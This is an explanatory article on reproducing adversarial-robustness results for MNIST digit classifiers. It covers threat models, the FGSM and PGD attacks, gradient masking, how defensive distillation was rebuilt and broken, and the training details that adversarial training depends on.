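# Reproducing adversarial-robustness results on MNIST: what a re-implemented defence can and cannot confirm

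## What is being claimed, and what does it mean to reproduce it?

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled examples. A network that labels almost every new picture correctly can still mislabel one that somebody has deliberately changed slightly, which is called an adversarial example. Since the mid-2010s researchers have published many defences, which are changes to the network, its training or the handling of its input that are meant to keep the labels correct under such attacks. Other researchers then rebuild a defence and compare their results with the published ones, very often on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

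Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, judged that few defences had withstood attacks designed for them, and that most papers proposing a defence were soon shown to be wrong. Whether such a paper is wrong depends on exactly what it claimed, starting with which attacker the defence was meant to resist.

### The threat model and robust accuracy

A threat model states the limits on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The capabilities are usually expressed as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images, and the ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels. On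 an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, moving every pixel by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 but an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A budget therefore means little without its norm. It also needs a pixel scale, since 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something small and replaceable secret, like a cryptographic key, but not the defence algorithm itself.

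With a threat model in place, robustness becomes a number. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th of $n$ test images, $y_i$ its true digit and $c(x)$ the label that the classifier gives to $x$. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' :\, \|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[c(x')=y_i]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the formula takes the minimum, an image scores 0 if any allowed change produces an error. When ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly.

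Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every permitted variant of an image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and only whole grey levels allowed, each pixel has at least 77 permitted values, so each image has at least 77⁷⁸⁴ permitted variants, a number of about 1,480 digits. Researchers instead run attacks, each of which searches the permitted set and returns one candidate. If the classifier mislabels the candidate, the image's true score is 0. If the classifier labels it correctly, the image counts as a success for the defence, although another permitted variant may still cause an error. The accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy. Running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if it survives all of them tightens the bound. A lower bound requires proving, for individual images, that no permitted variant causes an error, and the share of images with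 such a proof is the verified accuracy.

### Two attacks, step by step

The last layer of a digit classifier puts out ten numbers, the logits $z_0,\dots,z_9$, one per digit. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest. Training lowers a loss $L$, typically $-\log p_y$ for the correct label $y$, which is 0.41 here if the first class is correct. An attacker tries to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss increases as that pixel's value increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, also computes this one.

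Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose four pixels have the values 0.00, 0.45, 0.80 and 1.00, and the gradient entries at those pixels are +0.02, −0.50, −0.01 and +0.30. FGSM uses only the signs of these entries, so with ε = 0.3 the pixels move to 0.30, 0.15, 0.50 and 1.30. No pixel can exceed 1, so the last one is set back to 1.00.

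Such a crude step works because small changes across many pixels add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, the FGSM step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the shift is 19.6, though no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

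For a linear model FGSM is the worst possible ℓ∞ attack. A deep network is only roughly linear, and its gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With α = 0.1, the first step moves the same four pixels to 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 and 1.00. If the new gradient has the same signs except at the fourth pixel, where the loss now rises as the value falls, the second step gives 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. If the signs then stay the same, the third step gives 0.30, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.80. On the fourth step, the first three pixels would exceed the budget, so Π returns them to their third-step values, while the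 last pixel, which FGSM left at 1.00, falls to 0.70.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01, starting each time from a random point within the budget. An undefended network with 99.2% clean accuracy had already dropped to 6.4% under FGSM. They then used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated during training, and attacked the result in several ways. These are some of their white-box figures for one and the same network, at ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm:

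| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The network's weights and robust accuracy are the same in every row, and only the upper bound on that accuracy changes. A reader who saw only the FGSM row would overestimate the defence's robust accuracy by at least six percentage points.

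Papers also report an attack success rate, which some calculate over all test images and others only over the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. In the last row, the network misclassifies 10.7% of all test images under attack. It had already misclassified 1.2% before the attack, so the attack accounts for the other 9.5 percentage points. Dividing that by the 98.8% that were originally correct gives a success rate of 9.6%.

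### When the gradient misleads

Attacks can fail against a defence that isn't robust if it hides or distorts the gradients they follow, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, and accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Adversarial examples still exist, because a grey pixel of 0.45 at the edge of a pen stroke needs a push of only 0.06 to flip from 0 to 1. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. They also list signs of masking that anyone rebuilding a defence can check for: one-step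 attacks beat iterated ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or a larger budget fails to raise the success rate, which should reach 100% when there is no limit on the change.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the defence being tested. Athalye and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the finished defence and restrict it only by the threat model. Against the rounding defence, the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the label but treat it as leaving every pixel unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. Running a standard attack with its default settings is not enough, because its designers tuned those settings on earlier defences. Defensive distillation, an early and much-cited defence, scored well because it was tested with attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

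### Why MNIST

In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 255 (ink). The originals were pure black and white. The compilers introduced greys when they shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so most pixels are still at or near 0 or 255. No writer appears in both the training and the test set. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so results from a slow attack evaluated on only the first thousand may not represent the full test set. The test set was once larger. *The MNIST Database* mentions 60,000 test patterns, and *Cold Case* (2019) presents a reconstruction of the 50,000 that had gone missing.

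MNIST appeals to defence researchers largely for practical reasons. The compressed training images take up about 10 megabytes and need hardly any preparation, and an ordinary network trains on them in minutes. That speed helps a great deal with adversarial training, where 40 PGD steps add 40 gradient computations to every batch. Clean accuracy is also close to perfect. Athalye and colleagues mention a standard five-layer network at 99.3%, so researchers can attribute almost every error under attack to the attack itself.

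Goodfellow and colleagues argue that MNIST pixels should tolerate large changes because they encode little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after such changes. Budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 are therefore normal on MNIST, compared with 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, however, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. It tested only with FGSM, and 70% cannot be the robust accuracy of any defence at that budget.

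### Three acts called reproduction

Suppose a paper reports 95% accuracy under attack on MNIST. Someone could try to reproduce this result in three ways. In a re-run, they evaluate the model the authors released. In retraining, they run the authors' code again to obtain new weights. In a re-implementation, they write new code from the paper's description. Retraining and re-implementation each produce a copy, which is a defended model distinct from the authors' own.

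A defence is a method for training networks, but a robustness figure measures only one network trained with it. Re-running the evaluation on that network can show that the authors measured it badly, but not whether the method would work a second time. Retraining with the authors' code can test that, though it also repeats any bug in the code. Some variation between training runs is normal even without an attacker. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network five times with different random seeds, four runs had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%.

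Standard definitions of reproduction differ. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, calls a result "reproduced" if an independent group obtains it with the original authors' artifacts, such as code, scripts and data, and "replicated" if the group develops its own artifacts completely independently. ACM swapped the two words in 2020 to agree with other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so older computing papers may use them the other way round. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, classifies results by the data and tools used to obtain them. A result is "reproducible" if the data and tools are the same, "replicable" if the data are new, and "robust", in a sense unrelated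 to adversarial examples, if the data are the same but the tools are different, as with rewritten code.

| Act | From the authors | New | ACM's word | Word in Pineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Trained model | Evaluation at most | Reproduced | Reproducible |
| Retraining | Code and settings | Weights | Reproduced | Reproducible |
| Re-implementation | Description in the paper | Code and weights | Replicated | Robust |

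Neither scheme distinguishes a re-run from retraining, which is a serious omission for a defence. A team that rewrites the defence but uses the original attack code does not fit neatly under either of ACM's two terms.

Pineau and colleagues value re-implementation because published code can contain mistakes, and running it again repeats them. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* likewise rated a result confirmed only with the authors' own artifacts as weak evidence. But written descriptions contain mistakes too, including two in descriptions of the attacks explained above. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, documents a widely used collection of attack code but prints the FGSM formula without the sign function. Code written from that formula would move the first of the four example pixels by 0.006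 instead of 0.30, making most defences look very strong. Mądry and colleagues print the PGD formula with the gradient taken at the original image instead of the current one. Followed literally, the formula pushes each pixel in the same direction at every step and ends at or near the FGSM result. Re-implementation is also slow. For their study of the ICLR defences, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

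### A claim that can fail

A reproduction needs a definite claim to check. Athalye and colleagues recommend that a paper state the accuracy along with the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. Their example is 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They add that the paper must specify the defence completely, including every setting, and that releasing the code and the trained model is perhaps the most useful step.

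A claim in this form covers every attack inside the threat model, including those that nobody has invented yet, so one successful attack within the limits refutes it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Defeating that defence with small ℓ∞ changes may be a useful finding, but it does not refute the claim, because the attack is outside the threat model.

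Many published claims are narrower than this. Papernot and colleagues suggest reporting the library version, the attack's name and settings, and the resulting accuracy. Their example reports 97.9% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Such a claim is precise and easy to check, but it specifies one attack rather than what an attacker is able to do. A re-implementation that also reaches 97.9% under FGSM fully confirms the claim, but PGD might still reduce the same network's accuracy to nearly zero.

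## What happened when defensive distillation was rebuilt on MNIST?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that a new training procedure cut the success rate of an attack on an MNIST classifier from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little loss of clean accuracy. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence, made small changes to the attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images. The two results are compatible, and the softmax function at the end of the network accounts for most of the difference.

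### Two networks and a temperature

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, usually to save computing power. Defensive distillation gives both networks the same architecture and aims at robustness instead. It adds a number T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 20. The procedure has four steps:

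1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its ten probabilities. These soft labels replace the original ones. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

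Papernot and colleagues expected two benefits. An ordinary label forces the network to be certain about every training digit, even an illegible one. Soft labels record which digits resemble each other, which should keep the network from fitting individual images too closely. The researchers also expected the output to react less to small changes in the image. For pixel $k$, their derivation amounts to

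$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{T}\,p_i\sum_l p_l\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_k}\right)$$

They concluded that, for given logits, a higher temperature makes all of these derivatives smaller, but this is true only when the logits are small compared with T. If two classes have logits that differ by 10, the factor that multiplies the bracket is 0.000045 at T = 1 and 0.020 at T = 10, so the higher temperature makes the output far more sensitive.

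The finished network runs at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the weights would preserve the low sensitivity, but they called this an intuition that needed further analysis. They also pointed out that the second network fits its soft labels best when its outputs are identical to the teacher's. Any gain in robustness would therefore have to come from training that falls short of that optimum.

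### The original experiment

The MNIST network has nine layers: two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers with 64 filters each, another pooling layer, two fully connected layers of 200 units, and a softmax layer. Convolutional layers slide small filters, here 3 by 3, across the image, and pooling layers shrink the result. Papernot and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 128 images. They set the learning rate, which scales each weight update, to 0.1 and momentum (the share of the previous update carried into the next) to 0.5. Dropout of 0.5 switched off about half of the fully connected units at random in each training step. Clean accuracy was 99.51% without distillation and 99.05% with distillation at T = 20.

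They attacked the network with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and several co-authors had designed to change as few pixels as possible. The attacker chooses a target digit. For every pair of pixels, the attack computes α, the rate at which the target's score rises as the two pixels increase, and β, the combined rate for the other nine scores. Among pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, it picks the one with the largest −αβ, sets both pixels to 1, and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target digit or when it has changed more than 112 pixels, a seventh of the image. Papernot and colleagues chose that limit because people or anomaly detectors could notice larger changes.

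They drew 100 test images at random and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, which made 900 attempts per network:

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% |
| Distillation, T = 2 | 82.23% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% |

The bottom row corresponds to 4 successes in 900 attempts. With so many attempts, sampling error is far too small to explain the drop.

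Papernot and colleagues also estimated how much of an image the attacker has to change. Their estimate rose almost ninefold, from 1.55% of the pixels without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20. But 13.79% of an MNIST image is 108 pixels, just below the attack's cut-off of 112, so the second figure probably reflects that cut-off rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The paper lists FGSM among the attacks that future work should test. It nevertheless expresses confidence that distillation would not start an arms race. It describes existing attacks as approximately optimal against any model, and identifies no clear way for an attacker who knew about the distillation to exploit that knowledge.

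### The copy and its logits

Carlini and Wagner wrote new code in TensorFlow, whereas the original used Theano. They kept the nine layers and chose T = 100 as the hardest setting to attack. They lowered the learning rate slightly so that training converged faster. Clean accuracy was 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with it, close to the original figures. Carlini's web page *Defensive Distillation Attack Code* has the code for training both networks and attacking the distilled one.

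A direct comparison with the 0.45% is still impossible, because Carlini and Wagner quote that figure but report no success rate of their own for the unmodified attack. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they write that the success rate of their JSMA implementation also fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but again they give no figures, so their work confirms the direction of the original result but not its size.

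The choice of attack was also somewhat unclear. The published description of JSMA computes α and β from the logits, but the original researchers told Carlini and Wagner in private correspondence that they had used the softmax outputs when they attacked distilled networks. Anyone who re-implemented the evaluation from the published descriptions alone would have run a different attack.

Both versions fail on a distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner traced the failures to the size of the logits. During training, the softmax receives the logits divided by T. To output 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0 at T = 100, compared with 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1. Training at temperature T therefore makes the logits about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The mean sum was 5.8 for the undefended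 network and 482 for the distilled one, an 83-fold increase.

When the temperature returns to 1, these large logits are no longer scaled down. Logits of 200, 100 and 0 now give the first class a probability about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1. Such networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot distinguish this probability from 1, so the computer stores exactly 1. A small change to the image leaves the stored value at 1, and the computed gradient of the output is zero or nearly zero.

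The predicted digit is the one with the largest logit, and dividing all ten logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. Robust accuracy depends only on the predicted digits, so the scale of the logits cannot affect it.

Papernot and colleagues had observed the vanishing gradients themselves. On CIFAR-10, the mean gradient at T = 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother and therefore harder to attack, but larger logits alone can produce gradients this small without changing any predictions. 10⁻⁴⁰ is also below the range in which 32-bit floating-point numbers keep their full precision.

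Tiny gradients are enough to explain why JSMA fails when it uses the softmax outputs. If the derivatives are all zero, α and β are zero too, and no pair of pixels meets the attack's conditions.

The logits themselves don't saturate in this way, so JSMA must fail on them for another reason. Carlini and Wagner point out that it gives equal weight to changes in all ten logits, including those of digits to which the network assigns almost no probability. Suppose the correct digit has a logit of 10, the target 5 and some third digit −100. Changing a certain pair of pixels would raise the target to 15 and the third digit to −85, and leave the other logits unchanged. The network would then output the target. But the non-target logits would have risen by 15 in total, so β is positive and the attack skips the pair.

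Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger, but that can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 would also multiply α and β by 100, and the attack would choose the same pixels. Since JSMA on the logits works against ordinary networks, a distilled network's logits presumably differ from an ordinary network's in more than scale.

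### A small repair to the attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA. They computed the derivatives from the softmax outputs, they divided the logits by T before applying softmax, and they replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, which allowed them to change one pixel at a time instead of two. If $\hat p_j$ is the probability of digit $j$ after the division by T, and $t$ is the target, the attack picks the pixel $k$ with the largest value of

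$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat p_t}{\partial x_k}-\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{\partial \hat p_j}{\partial x_k}$$

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and the second term vanishes. The repaired attack changes the pixel that most increases the target's probability. It divides by T only to choose pixels. The defended network, running at T = 1, still determines whether the attack has succeeded.

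| | Original paper | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, undefended | 99.51% | 99.4% |
| Clean accuracy, distilled | 99.05% (T = 20) | 99.1% (T = 100) |
| Attack | JSMA on softmax outputs | Repaired JSMA |
| Attack success, undefended | 95.89% | 86% |
| Attack success, distilled at T = 100 | 0.45% | 96.4% |

Successful attacks changed an average of 36.4 pixels on the rebuilt distilled network, compared with 45 on the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner report 36.4 pixels as 4.7% of the image because they counted 768 pixels instead of 784, but the correct figure is only slightly lower, at 4.6%.

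The table's figures for the distilled network are enough to show that the defence fails. An attacker who changes 36 pixels on average, far fewer than the 112 that the original experiment allowed, can almost always make the network output the chosen digit. The table does not show that distillation makes a network easier to attack, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to the distilled network, and they call the comparison with the undefended one not entirely fair.

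### FGSM and the defence of the defence

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel published further results in the defence's favour in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), which does not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack. They tested FGSM, which the original paper had left for later. Using the original setup, they trained an undefended network and several distilled ones, and attacked all 10,000 test images with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of images against the undefended network and on fewer than 1.5% against the network distilled at T = 100.

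These measurements and Carlini and Wagner's can both be right, because a success rate applies only to the attack used to measure it. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient would be enough. But where the computer has rounded the gradient to zero, FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged, whether or not adversarial examples exist nearby. A model can therefore have an accuracy of about 98% under FGSM and a robust accuracy close to zero.

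The two papers also use different threat models, an ℓ0 limit for JSMA and an ℓ∞ limit for FGSM. After July 2016, a defender could therefore still have argued that distillation worked under the ℓ∞ norm.

Rounding may not fully explain why FGSM fails. If the attacker divides the logits by T first, the gradients should return to a normal size, but Carlini and Wagner report that distillation remained effective against FGSM and that they could not explain why. Part of the reason may be that FGSM is a weak attack. When they gave it a random target digit and set no fixed limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on only 42% of images even against their undefended MNIST network.

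### Measuring the distance to an error

The longer paper by Carlini and Wagner settled the question for ℓ∞ and two other norms. Instead of asking whether an attack succeeds within a fixed budget, they searched for the smallest change δ that turns an image $x$ into a chosen target digit $t$. Their attacks minimise

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

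while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. With κ = 0, the function $f$ is positive as long as some other digit has a larger logit than the target, and it falls to zero when the target catches up. The constant $c$ balances the size of the change against progress towards the target, and the attack searches for the smallest value that works.

This design avoids the problems that stopped JSMA. It compares logits directly, so no softmax can saturate. The formula uses only the target class and the other class with the largest logit, so digits with low logits don't affect the result. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, dividing $c$ by 100 compensates.

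The ℓ2 attack minimises this expression directly. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time excluding the pixel whose change contributed least, until it cannot find an adversarial example by changing only the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, a direct search works badly because the norm depends only on the largest change, and the search keeps switching between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold in steps.

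They ran all three attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. They describe the training settings as identical to the original ones, although they list a momentum of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The table gives the mean size of the change, first for a random target and then for whichever target was hardest to reach:

| Norm | Undefended, random target | Distilled, random target | Undefended, hardest target | Distilled, hardest target |
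|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 33 | 36 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 2.60 | 2.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, but that alone would prove little because the size of the change was unlimited. The stronger evidence is that the changes were small. Even for the hardest target, the ℓ0 attack changed an average of 36 pixels, about a third of the original limit. The ℓ∞ attack needed an average distance of 0.25 for the hardest target, which is below the budget of 0.3 at which FGSM had almost always failed. The defence therefore fails under both threat models in which Papernot and his co-authors had reported success.

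Distilled networks required slightly larger changes than undefended ones, so they may be slightly more robust. But the temperature doesn't seem to provide the protection the original paper attributed to it. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between temperature and the mean ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example. Yet the success rate of JSMA, the older attack, fell sharply as the temperature rose.

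### Attacks that ignore the defended network's gradients

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network also fool another trained for the same task. Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended network and then showed the resulting images to a distilled one. To make the first network misclassify the images more strongly, they raised κ in the formula above, the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the others. Nearly all the images transferred between two ordinary networks at κ = 20. Distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it, as complete success against a distilled network required κ = 40.

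Papernot, McDaniel and other researchers reported a similar result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They evaded defensive distillation with a substitute, a network that the attacker trains to imitate the victim. The substitute has ordinary gradients, and adversarial examples made with it transfer to the distilled network. They treat distillation as a case of gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), an overview of the field, concludes more generally that transfer can defeat any defence that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the network's wrong predictions in place.

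*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports a further test using the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's output label and no gradients. FGSM again failed against distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. The paper also credits Carlini and Wagner with finding that the original attacks recover almost fully when applied to the logits. This is too simple for JSMA, because the version that uses the logits was one of the two that failed.

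### The revised defence

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), inventors of the defence, accept that attackers can evade the original version with substitute models or with optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They also accept the diagnosis of gradient masking, which is that distillation destroyed the gradients FGSM and JSMA rely on without reducing the model's errors.

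Their revised defence still trains two networks in sequence but keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The first network learns from ordinary labels. It then processes each training image several times with dropout switched on, so that a different random set of units is missing each time. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is uncertain about that image. With $z^m(x)$ for the logits in pass $m$ of $N$, and $\bar z(x)$ for their mean, the uncertainty is

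$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\big(z^m_j(x)-\bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

The second network has an eleventh class for outliers. Its training labels assign this class a probability of $a\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max}$ and the correct digit the rest, where $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty for image $x$, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty in the data, and $a$ is a constant. Papernot and McDaniel set $a$ to 0.9, so an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its digit. An extra term in the training loss is meant to protect against the very small changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack finds.

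Papernot and McDaniel tested the revised defence on MNIST with a different network, trained for 10 epochs. It lowered clean accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28%, a drop of 1.13 percentage points, compared with the half a point reported for the original version at T = 20. Against an undefended network, a variant of FGSM, JSMA and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack caused errors on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images respectively. The revised defence recovered the right digit or flagged an outlier for a large share of the images from the first two attacks, as long as the ℓ2 change stayed below 4. Carlini and Wagner's attack could still evade it when the confidence setting κ was between 2 and 2.5.

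This time Papernot and McDaniel also looked for gradient masking. They generated adversarial examples on substitute networks, some with the defence and some without, and found error rates similar to those from direct attacks. If the defence had only hidden its gradients, the examples from the substitutes should have caused many more errors than the direct attacks. Papernot and McDaniel describe the evaluation as preliminary. Even a successful re-implementation of this version would not support the 2015 claim, because the revised defence no longer raises the temperature.

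## Which details of architecture and training must the copy share?

The slightly lower learning rate in Carlini and Wagner's copy of defensive distillation hardly matters, because the large logits come from the temperature. Adversarial training is more sensitive to such changes because all of its robustness has to come from the training run. In 2019 and 2024, two research teams published faulty versions that made adversarial training look worse than it is.

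### The training loop on MNIST

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$, and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation attacks the network with its weights fixed, and the outer minimisation trains the weights on the resulting images. If the largest loss for an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct digit has a probability above one half under every permitted change, so the image has no adversarial example within the budget.

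Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with this loop:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, which is 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take 40 PGD steps of 0.01 towards a higher loss.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with their correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.
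5. Continue with the next batch. When an image comes up again in a later epoch, it gets a new random start.

The clean images are only starting points. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes this as adversarial training in which the clean images have zero weight in the loss.

Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for this network, so Mądry and colleagues support the shortcut with experiments. In these, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that it ended in many different places with very similar losses. This suggests that one start per image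 is enough for training.

The number and size of the attack's steps have to fit the perturbation budget of 0.3. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget in 30 steps, while one that starts 0.3 below that value can get no further than 0.1 above it. With 7 steps of 0.01, the attack could move each pixel by only 0.07 from its random starting point, and the network would train on perturbations that were mostly random noise.

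*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain the defence for budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. The retraining used 40 attack steps of 2ε/40, which lets a pixel cross the whole permitted range at any budget. Training failed at every budget above 0.3. At 0.5 and above it had to fail, because the attacker can turn every image grey. At 0.4 the attacker cannot do this, since a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so the failure there may reflect the training settings more than the task.

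The network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2 by 2 pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The paper does not give the learning rate, the batch size or the number of training steps, so anyone working from the paper alone would have to guess them. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) includes the training code and a configuration file that sets the batch size, the number of training steps, the random seed and the details of the attack.

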